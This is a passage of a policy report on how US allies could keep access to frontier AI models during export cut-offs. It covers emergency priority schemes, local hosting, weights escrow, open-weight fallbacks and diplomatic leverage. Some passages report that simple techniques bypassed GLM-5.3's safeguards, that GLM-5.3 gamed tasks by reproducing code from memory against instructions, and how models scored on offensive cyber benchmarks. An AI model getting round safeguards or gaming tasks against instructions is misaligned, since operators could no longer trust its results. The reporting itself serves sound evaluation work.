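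The Act also gives the president a wider power to make companies accept contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War but has hardly used it since, and Rozenshtein considers its limits largely untested. Under the regulations, a company may normally refuse a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A rating should therefore get a hospital faster service from a model already on sale, but it is much less certain to get a cyber agency a version with fewer safeguards that the provider does not sell to anyone.

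The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could use the same priority to buy AI chips for a public cloud ahead of other customers. That would increase the government's supply by diverting chips from the customers next in line.

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which is a weakness for a standing arrangement. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably place new orders under open-ended contracts that already carry a rating. An agreement rated before a crisis would therefore be safer than one written during it.

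The Defense Production Act (DPA) powers were next due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years and add conditions for using priorities and allocations. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October that the administration would use funding under the Act to raise fuel production, so the Act was evidently still in use after the expiry date.

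### Where allies stand in the American queue

The Act's definition of national defence includes critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so an American agency could choose to give a priority rating to an order that serves an allied hospital.

The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with friendly governments that help them get priority for military supplies. India became the eighteenth partner in August 2024. If the Danish defence ministry orders a radar part from an American company with a long waiting list, Denmark can ask the Pentagon to support the order. If the Pentagon agrees, it assigns the order a rating, and the company must move the part up its queue. In return, Denmark encourages its own companies to give American orders priority. The arrangements are not legally binding. They cover defence goods and services, so a similar arrangement for AI would need to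 include civilian bodies such as hospitals and grid operators.

A rating also does not authorize exports. Denmark, Japan and India all had security-of-supply arrangements in June 2026, but the Commerce Department's order still denied their citizens access.

The Act can also work against allies. In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked it to get medical masks from 3M, and asked the company to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly that health workers there depended on its masks. Within days they agreed that 3M would bring in more masks from its factories in China and keep supplying its foreign customers. The dispute ended well because 3M had another source. A frontier provider with full data centres might not have one, and a rated order from an American agency would then move an allied hospital further back in the queue.

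Washington has tended to put American users first even when there is no emergency. In late 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which opens the Energy Department's supercomputers to AI research. Sofi (2026) notes in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that the order creating the mission gave American companies detailed ways to join, but gave allies only one sentence about exploring cooperation "to the extent appropriate". All 24 partners announced in December 2025 were American. Sofi wants Washington to offer Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, the same kind of agreement as the companies. Officials would approve access in advance for agreed defence projects, review exploratory projects individually and notify Congress of large allocations. The proposal concerns research, but an emergency scheme could also approve some uses in advance and review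 others individually.

The Senate's GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority for advanced chips before companies could export them to countries of concern, ExecutiveGov reported. The bill does not target allies, but it would put the principle of serving Americans first into the law on chip sales, and Congress could extend it to cover exports to allies.

### Priority calls and Europe's responders on retainer

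Telephone networks have handled a similar problem for decades. After an earthquake, so many people call at once that the officials managing the response cannot get through. The US government's GETS service gives enrolled officials and infrastructure staff an access number and a personal code that move their calls to the front of the queue for the next free line, without cutting off calls in progress.

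A companion service for mobile phones sorts its users into five levels, with national leaders at the top and staff working on long-term recovery at the bottom. To protect the public, the original design gave emergency callers about one in four of the radio channels that came free and left the rest for everyone else. An AI provider could likewise cap the share of its capacity that listed users may take. Ordinary customers would then keep a minimum service, and the provider would have less reason to resist the scheme.

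The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides people from private security companies under contract to help after serious attacks. ENISA runs it with €36 million over three years. National cyber authorities and response teams can ask for help, as can EU institutions and some associated non-EU countries. They should get an answer within 48 hours. If several ask at once, officials weigh the severity of each incident, the type of organisation affected, the risk of it spreading across borders and what the applicant has already done for itself.

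The reserve also lets a country spend responders' hours it does not need for an emergency on preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences, so the money is not wasted. An AI reserve could likewise let members use spare tokens to scan their own software for flaws. They would get something for their money every year and stay in practice.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What they get | What allies get |
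|---|---|---|---|
| Rated orders | American agencies and their contractors | A place ahead of unrated orders | A rating if Washington agrees |
| Security-of-supply arrangements | Defence ministries of partner countries | Support in getting an American rating | Non-binding priority for defence supplies |
| GETS | Enrolled American officials and infrastructure staff | The next free line | Nothing, as it serves American needs |
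| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | National cyber authorities, response teams and EU bodies | Private experts, with a reply within 48 hours | Help for some associated countries |

### Choosing users before the emergency

Governments can build their priority lists from existing ones. EU law required each member state to identify its critical entities in eleven sectors, including energy, health, water and banking, by 17 July 2026. A national cyber agency could ask each organisation on that list what would happen if it lost the model for an hour, a day or a week, what it could use instead, including its own fallback systems, and how many tokens it would need. The agency could then distinguish a control room that uses the model to interpret alarms from a hospital's billing department.

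The rule for dividing chips among ranked users matters more than the ranking itself. Suppose the reserve has 1,850 chips and three users request 2,500 in total: 500 for hospitals, 300 for a cyber-defence team and 1,700 for the tax office. If everyone takes the same percentage cut, each gets 74% of its request, which leaves the cyber team with 222 chips and the tax office with 1,258. Under strict priority, the hospitals and the cyber team get everything they requested and the tax office gets the remaining 1,050. Strict priority is better in this case, but it gives every organisation a strong reason to lobby for a place in the top class. A promise to treat allied hospitals like American ones also requires a shared set of classes. If the provider puts American hospitals in a higher class than Danish ones, applying equal cuts within each class will not give them equal treatment.

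The pandemic consortium favoured experienced teams, which made sense because unprepared teams would have wasted scarce machine time. Ranking emergency access the same way would favour the organisations that need help least. Woodward and Rogoyski describe "trailing-edge" bodies with small budgets and old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but cannot easily use AI defences. Giving them tokens directly might achieve little. The national agency could instead use its own allocation to scan a small water company's systems and send it the fixes, so the company would not need an account.

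Checking users in advance is mostly paperwork, and the provider can share the work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already gives its most advanced cyber models to organisations with verified defensive duties, as Lehane describes. A national vetting agency could publish its criteria, which the United States has not done for its trusted-partner list, and keep the names secret. It would confirm that each organisation exists and does what it says, name the people who may use the account, inspect how they protect their passwords, and repeat the checks every year.

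### What the provider has to build

Commercial AI services already have most of what emergency access requires, because providers can tell their customers apart and serve some of them first. OpenAI and Anthropic sell faster or more dependable service at a higher price, and cloud companies let customers reserve a fixed throughput. Emergency access also requires a priority class that ranks above every paid one and that customers cannot buy.

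When a request arrives, the provider's gateway uses the attached key to look up the user's class and limit. If the queue is short, it treats the request like any other. If the wait passes a threshold, it pauses batch work, then slows free users, and admits listed users up to their limits. It records each step so that an auditor can later compare how long American and allied hospitals waited. This is largely ordinary engineering, but someone has to set the threshold beforehand and test the whole sequence while the system is busy.

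The keys need more protection than a caller's GETS code. Someone who steals a GETS code can make priority calls, but someone who steals a cyber agency's key could use a powerful model ahead of other customers during the agency's emergency. The provider could tie each key to a physical device, cap spending on it and watch for unusual use. The provider should be able to suspend one key without affecting the others, and the national agency should be able to issue a replacement at any hour.

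To avoid building a means of cutting off only allied users, the provider could leave nationality out of the software that decides whom to serve. For a hospital, that software would record only that the key belongs to a hospital in the top priority class. The provider would still have each customer's country in its billing records, and a government could order it to link the two sets of data. But its engineers would have to build that link first, and the auditor would see them do it.

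### When the list grows too long

Every organisation has a reason to be on a priority list for emergency compute, and officials have little reason to refuse. The American government had this problem when it tried to list the country's critical sites after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security asked the states for entries while it was deciding how to share out security grants. By January 2006 the list had 77,069 sites, with more in Indiana than in New York, and the department's inspector general found a petting zoo and a popcorn factory on it.

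In the sizing example, the reserve needs about one chip for every eleven people on the list, which costs about $2,400 per person per year when the chips are idle. German officials expected the EU's main cyber-security law, which covers far more organisations than the critical-entities list, to apply to around 29,500 in their country. If each one enrolled ten people, Germany would need about 27,000 chips, and keeping them idle would cost over $700 million a year.

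Priority ranks can become inflated, just as lists of priority users can. In the Second World War, American officials gave so many military orders the top priority rating that steel mills could no longer tell which to fill first, and the officials responded by creating higher ratings. In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a different method, the Controlled Materials Plan. It gave each major claimant, such as the army or the navy, a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its own projects, so any metal a claimant gave to an unimportant factory left it with less for important ones.

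AI access could work the same way. Each country would have a fixed number of tokens a day, and its national agency would decide which users got them. If the agency added low-priority users, they would take tokens from the country's own hospitals, and the hospitals would object. Governments would fight over the quotas instead, and large allies would probably win a larger share than their need justified. But they would have that argument in the open every few years, when no one was waiting for emergency access.

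Some capture would remain within each country. A ministry may favour the national airline, or a technology contractor may persuade the agency to list its clients. Removing members that fail the annual login test would exclude those that signed up only for the status, but it could also exclude a rural hospital whose only technician was on holiday. The agency should therefore telephone members before removing them.

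## Can local hosting and open-weight models soften a cut-off?

A priority rank and a token quota do not help a Danish hospital if the American government orders its provider to stop serving foreigners. Users can protect themselves by keeping more of the system in their own country, starting with the data centre and going as far as the model weights. Each step gives them more control, but often over an older or weaker model than the one they would lose in a cut-off.

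### From a local building to local weights

The smallest step is for the foreign provider to open a data centre in the user's country. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. EU residents operate it, and Amazon designed it to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the company's network, which protects European users against a damaged cable or a fault in Virginia. But Amazon still owns it and has to obey American orders. In June 2026, companies that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, so it made no difference whose platform customers used.

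A country may also have to accept new conditions to get a local data centre. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus. A host government could seize a data centre in a dispute, which gives it some bargaining power, but the provider can encrypt the weights and hold the keys abroad, leaving the government with the chips but no usable model.

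A local company can instead run the foreign provider's software in its own data centres, with its own staff. The French defence company Thales does this with Google's cloud software through a subsidiary, S3NS. France's cyber-security agency certified S3NS in December 2025 under a standard that excludes operators controlled from outside Europe. In Germany, SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would offer OpenAI's models to public bodies from 2026 through Delos, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud software.

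If Washington ordered Google to close French accounts, the staff of S3NS could keep running the version they had, but they would get no more security updates and the service would become steadily less safe. American export law also applies to American technology abroad, so a local operator that kept supplying a forbidden model could lose access to American chips and software. So this arrangement protects ordinary cloud services better than it protects a closed model.

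Local suppliers can be useful even when Washington is not involved. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. The refiner moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company, and sued Microsoft, which restored the service about a week later. Nayara could switch quickly because email services work much alike, which is not true of frontier models.

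A closed model can also be installed on machines that have no connection to its developer. Google has sold its Gemini models this way since August 2025, and NATO's communications agency bought the same disconnected platform that November for an analysis and training centre in Poland. Because the weights are on site, the developer cannot switch the model off remotely, and it will keep running after a political cut-off or the developer's bankruptcy, provided that its licence keys do not expire. The owner still needs the developer for new versions and the chip maker for spare parts. If one chip in twenty fails each year, a cluster of 64 loses about three in its first year, so the owner should buy spares before any dispute.

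A disconnected system also has only the chips its owner bought, so it can't draw on more when demand rises. Few frontier developers offer such systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their strongest models on services they control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Buying from a domestic developer avoids part of the problem. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to run its models on French-controlled infrastructure, although the chips still come from abroad.

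### Weights in escrow

Software buyers have used escrow for decades. The seller deposits its source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the buyer if a stated event occurs, usually the seller's bankruptcy. No frontier AI provider has publicly agreed to do this with model weights. Microsoft's plan to keep copies of its code in Switzerland comes closest, but it covers cloud software rather than model weights.

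An escrow agreement for weights would have to specify who can open the deposit. The provider could store encrypted weights in the dependent state and divide the key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 (a real one would have up to 78 digits). The provider hides it in the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x² and gives each of five custodians one point: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. Any three custodians can use their points to work out the curve and calculate f(0), which is the key. Two custodians cannot, because for every possible key, a curve of this kind passes through both their points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that two points reveal nothing about the key.

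If the provider, the American government and the ally each held one share and two neutral institutions held the other two, the Americans could not block a release and the ally could not force one alone. Washington would probably refuse this arrangement, with good reason. If it withdrew a model because attackers could misuse it, the three foreign custodians could still unlock a copy and defeat the withdrawal. The neutral custodians would also risk American penalties for releasing the copy.

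Washington might accept a deposit of an older model that the custodians could release after a bankruptcy or a long outage, but not after a safety withdrawal. To be useful, the deposited model would have to be better than what the user could download for free. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, so a deposit older than that would add little except a more trusted origin. A newer model would be worth much more to the ally, but the producer state has the most reason to keep control of new models.

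### Open weights stored at home

Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not need anyone to grant them emergency access. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a licence that lets others run it on their own infrastructure. A ministry that has downloaded the weights and has the machines to run them can keep using the model through a political cut-off, an outage at Moonshot or a shortage elsewhere. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that developers cannot change or retire such a model once people are using it.

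None of these arrangements helps against a new threat that only a restricted model can counter, because users cannot store a copy of a model they have never had.

| Arrangement | After an order from the producer state | After the provider fails | In a shortage | Still needed from abroad | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data centre on allied soil | Stops | Survives a fault elsewhere, but not the provider's collapse | Helps if the contract reserves chips | Everything | Yes |
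| Cloud run by a local company | May continue for a time, at legal risk | Continues without updates | Limited to its own chips | Updates, licences, chips | Yes |
| Closed model on disconnected machines | Continues at the installed version | Continues | Limited to its own chips | New versions, spare parts, perhaps keys | Yes, for some models |
| Weights in escrow | Depends on the custodians | Available after release | Helps if chips are ready | Fresh deposits, chips | No public case for a frontier model |
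| Open weights at home | Continues | Continues | Limited to its own chips | Spare parts, later models | Yes |

### How good is the fallback?

Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026. A week later, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared the model with leading closed models on two cyberattack tests.

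The first, ExploitBench, tests how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24%. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

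The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. K3's overall rating is less certain than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Both tests measure attack, so they are only indirect evidence of how well K3 would help a defender. A team using K3 could probably reproduce a crash but might struggle to prove that the flaw lets an attacker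 take control, and teams often need that proof to decide what to repair first.

The fallback improved within weeks, when the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic gains nothing commercially by praising a cheaper rival, though it wants governments to take the risk of open releases seriously. The security company Irregular found a wider gap when it compared GLM-5.3 with a newer closed model.

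| Open model | Test | Open model's result | Closed model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Take control through browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average, for the best |
| Kimi K3 | Finish a 32-step network attack | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10, for the best two |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's software attacks | 12% of attempts | 14%, for Mythos |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a different set |

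Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber ability vary. AISI puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and the American government puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on an index that combines several tests. On general ability, Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American limits on chips and on copying from American models could stretch it to nine months.

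The number of months by which open-weight models lag closed ones is a poor guide to what a user would lose in a cut-off, because progress is uneven. On short cyber tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. But Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, did far better than it in Anthropic's Firefox test. A team using Mythos Preview to find browser flaws would have lost most of that advantage by falling back on GLM-5.2.

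### Holding the weights is not enough

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 18 to 35 chips. Each conversation in progress also takes up memory, and spreading the work over more chips makes the answers faster. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

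At $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year. If each chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, they could serve roughly 700 critical staff at peak, under the assumptions used for the emergency reserve of 1,850 chips. A model as large as K3 may well run more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which a small state could afford but a rural hospital could not.

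A user without a computing cluster can rent one, but this may make it dependent on American companies again. Many users run open-weight models on those companies' machines, and Washington could order the companies to cut them off. Moonshot's own service is no substitute either. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

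Smaller models cost much less to run. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and it fits on a single H100. It is far weaker than K3, but a hospital could use it to summarise documents while its usual model is down.

### What the fallback costs

Installing closed weights in more places gives thieves more targets. If each site independently had a 2% chance of theft in a year, ten sites would have an 18% chance of at least one theft. The real probabilities are unknown, but a provider will reasonably ask an ally to prove that its data centre is secure before sending a copy. Open weights avoid this risk because anyone can already download them.

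Open-weight models give dependent states a supply that nobody can cut off, but they also create risks that fall largely on other people. Any criminal group with enough chips can run them too. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban an attacker or withdraw the model, and skilled users can strip out its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

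The operator has to replace the missing safeguards itself. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the correct answer, although Irregular had told it not to. Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. A grid operator might accept such a model for reading alarm logs but not for changing grid settings.

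Stored models also fall behind newer ones. K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). Giving a stored model current documents makes up for missing knowledge but not for weaker abilities.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In a joint report to the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls their release a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China. It compares them with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly right, since a downloaded model can run without any connection to its maker. The committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave.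 Keeping a model offline does not stop it from giving subtly bad advice.

Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new weights, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Washington could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. After reports in July 2026 that it was considering limits, 179 start-up founders and member companies objected, followed two days later by a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the same government could control both a dependent state's main supply and its fallback. They advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, because neither government can recall a file on a disconnected disk. Non-Chinese models would spread the risk, and a group of British companies planned to release an open-weight one in late 2026. But the House committee finds no American rival that matches the Chinese models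 on price and performance.

### Does a trailing model do enough?

Local hosting and open-weight models can probably soften a cut-off for most defensive work. Many routine tasks never needed a frontier model, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty in its short cyber tests. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15, at advertised prices. Semafor's opinion column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* found K3's search for security flaws unimpressive but said open models worked well for simple, high-volume jobs.

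Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI, a safety organisation, replied that people overstate this defensive benefit.

How well a stored model protects a defender depends largely on the attacker. A criminal gang that downloads GLM-5.3 has the same model as a defender who stored it, and the defender also knows its own network. Against a foreign intelligence service that has obtained the newest closed model, the defender would be several months behind. This is a reason to give hospitals and water companies a stored model as their main protection, and to save the harder negotiations over guaranteed frontier access for the few agencies that face such opponents.

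### What a critical user can do now

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, with a domestically hosted open-weight model as a third. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June 2026, when the order named only Anthropic's two newest models, but not during the near-simultaneous chatbot outages of 3 September, or if an order covered every American provider. For most American allies, a frontier supplier under another government would have to be Chinese, and few hospitals could send it patient records. Running Chinese open-weight models on local machines avoids sending the records to the supplier. The American government also favours diverse suppliers and local control for its own use. A June 2026 memorandum told its national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their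 systems.

Storing the weights is the cheap part, because K3 fits on one large disk. The user should keep two copies in different buildings and record a digital fingerprint of the file so staff can detect any alteration. The user should also store the inference software, chip drivers and licence on the same disk, since the websites that supply them may be unavailable too. Three stronger open models appeared between June and August 2026, but each replacement requires new testing, so updating the stored model twice a year is probably often enough.

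Securing the computing capacity to run an open-weight model takes more planning than obtaining the model. A national agency could keep one cluster for many small organisations, or reserve machines with a domestic company. In ordinary times the cluster could handle routine work such as sorting logs, so that staff notice faults before an emergency.

Switching to a fallback model needs rehearsal because instructions written for one model often work badly with another. A hospital could collect 200 past cases with known correct answers and run them through both its usual model and the fallback. If the usual model gets 190 right and the fallback gets 170, staff can study the failures and decide which kinds of case a person must check during an outage. Running the same cases through the usual model every week would also reveal less obvious declines in service, such as the extra refusals that followed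 Anthropic's stricter filter for Fable 5.

In the drill, technicians block the main provider at the firewall without warning the ward and time how long the fallback takes to answer real requests. They check that passwords work, that the fallback can reach only the records it needs, and that staff can withdraw its permissions at once. Then they reconnect the main provider and copy across whatever staff entered during the drill, so that nothing is missing for the next shift.

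## Can allies make a cut-off too costly to order?

Drills shorten the disruption after access stops. Allies can also try to prevent a cut-off by ensuring that Washington or its companies would lose something if it were ordered. How well that works depends on why a government cuts off its allies, and many Europeans saw the June 2026 order as a sign of coercion to come.

### Coercion or collateral damage?

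*Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes an imagined case of coercion in which President Trump claims the power to shut foreigners out of American cloud and AI services and blames European digital rules and taxes. In that scenario, Europe could presumably regain access by changing its laws.

The real order came with no such demand. The Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to deal with a reported hole in Fable 5's safeguards. Reiners calls the order a kneejerk response with the only tool the administration had. Any order under export law has to target foreigners, whatever the motive. Leicht, writing that weekend, criticized allied governments for assuming that an order so bad for them must be aimed at them, when in his view they were collateral damage.

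The exemption of 26 June is harder to explain as an oversight. Allied representatives had already raised the matter with Lutnick in person at Evian, but he still exempted only organisations in the United States. He put the allies second, though he asked them for nothing, so this was not coercion either. RUSI sees the June order as part of a longer shift in which governments treat access to frontier models as a security matter and decide it outside open politics.

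Allies' leverage works best on a government that wants something from them. An official who hopes to trade restored access for lower digital taxes will consider how Europe might retaliate, and a credible threat can change his mind. The same threat cannot deter an official who is not thinking about Europe, though it may get allies onto an exemption list sooner once the order is issued.

### Data centres in return for access

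American AI companies are short of electricity and building sites, and some allies have both. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises Britain, Japan, South Korea and similar states to build secure data centres with frontier developers in return for guaranteed access. It argues that the companies would also gain, because data centres abroad would give them more bargaining power against their own government.

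Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They argue that even a single-digit share of world supply would give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. By their figures, a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Closing 500 megawatts for 18 days, the length of the June controls, would therefore cost the operator roughly $600 million. But that loss would fall on the company, not on the department that issued the order, and the host would also cut off its own users of those machines. Part of the EU's small share consists of public supercomputers, and the EU would gain nothing by closing them.

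How much a host country can ask of AI companies depends largely on how fast data centres can be built there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, and that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million. An American company that built such a site in Germany instead of at home would therefore lose around $800 million, not counting the cost of any access guarantee. Finland and Canada come much closer to the United States in their ranking and have more to offer. Faster permits would probably improve Germany's bargaining position more than subsidies would.

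The United Arab Emirates tops that ranking and hosts an OpenAI campus, yet the June order, which covered another company's models, treated its citizens like all other foreigners. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios afterwards that strategic partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed.

Forethought's most extreme idea, meant for a much later stage, is that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access. That threat would not be credible over anything like the June order, and an ally that carried it out would be responding to a regulator's mistake with an armed attack.

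### Companies as advocates

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, prefers contracts. He proposes framework agreements between governments and major developers, covering both the models the state itself uses and the terms for its private firms. These would protect well against an exporter that raises prices, because a country with several suppliers can switch. They would help somewhat against one that diverts scarce compute to other uses. Leicht thinks no country can fully remove the risk of a complete cut-off, because running its whole economy on domestically built models and hardware would bankrupt it before any cut-off happened.

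Large allied customers also give AI companies a reason to lobby against a cut-off. Forethought advises allies to use frontier AI heavily and to insist on the same commercial terms that American firms get. Macron told the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if it might stop at any moment, according to Japan Today's *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Buyers such as NATO have been more willing to accept that risk.

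Anthropic lobbied hard in June because it had lost every customer for both models, so its interests were almost the same as those of its foreign customers. The letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to Americans, which reduced the company's incentive to lobby. An order that cut off only Danish users would cost Anthropic far less, and the more heavily Danes used the model, the more they would lose. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* concludes that European revenue gives Europe limited leverage because it helps to pay for training and data centres.

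Forethought also suggests that allies invest billions in AI companies in return for access. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, but ordinary shares carry no right to use its AI, and the American government reviews foreign investments that carry special rights. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wanted to attract Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. The Decoder calls this unrealistic, partly because the company is deeply patriotic. A move would also take years, and the American government could control the export of its model weights.

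### Chipmaking machines and memory

Allies have a stronger position in the supply chain for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength*, Meyers (2026) argues that Europe should aim to develop technologies the rest of the world cannot do without, and worry less about shielding itself from foreign ones. Forethought suggests that allies threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of America if Washington refuses them access, but concedes that the idea is far outside acceptable politics today.

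Threats to supply can change this American administration's policy. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China. When a shortage of rare earths, the metals that car and weapons makers need for magnets, reached American factories, officials agreed to lift the restrictions. They did so in early July, after China agreed to resume exports. Leicht's claim that no economic incentive truly binds the administration is therefore too strong.

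The Dutch could not easily repeat this. Chip factories already own ASML's machines, so a halt in deliveries would reduce the supply of chips only months later, long after an 18-day order had ended. Unlike China, the Netherlands also depends on the United States for its security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so Washington could retaliate through the same industry. Brookings opposes any use of these positions as pressure because it would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid, though it considers mutual dependence a reason for restraint on all sides. Halting memory exports would have an effect sooner, since every new AI chip needs memory, but Leicht doubts that South Korea would risk its American security guarantee.

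### What have allies obtained?

| Who asked | Request | What they could offer or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Guaranteed access to American chips and models | Its signature on Pax Silica | No guarantee, even an informal one |
| France | Freedom from copying American controls on chip exports | Its consent to the EU's signature | An informal assurance |
| G7 partners | A "trusted partners" scheme | Future purchases of American AI | Talks, but no scheme |
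| Britain | Early access to new models for safety tests | The best-funded government testing body | Access restored within weeks, for an uncertain period |

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made leverage over AI an official aim in an April speech, before the cut-off (Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026)). Four days after the June order, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was "not a bystander", because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). British users had already lost both models by then, so early testing had given Britain knowledge of the models without protecting its access to them.

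In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed a Telegraph report from the day before that Washington had again allowed early testing. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute also had something to offer, since American companies learn about faults in their own models from its tests. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

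The EU's signature mattered to Washington, which wants European help against China's hold on critical minerals. But the EU signed on 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. France had withheld its consent until it got its assurance on chip exports. The difference suggests that allies should ask for access before they sign, though France's request was also easier for Washington to grant. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU would intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. An EU delegation was arranging a regular dialogue with Washington on technology, including frontier models, but Regnier ruled out bargaining over European legislation.

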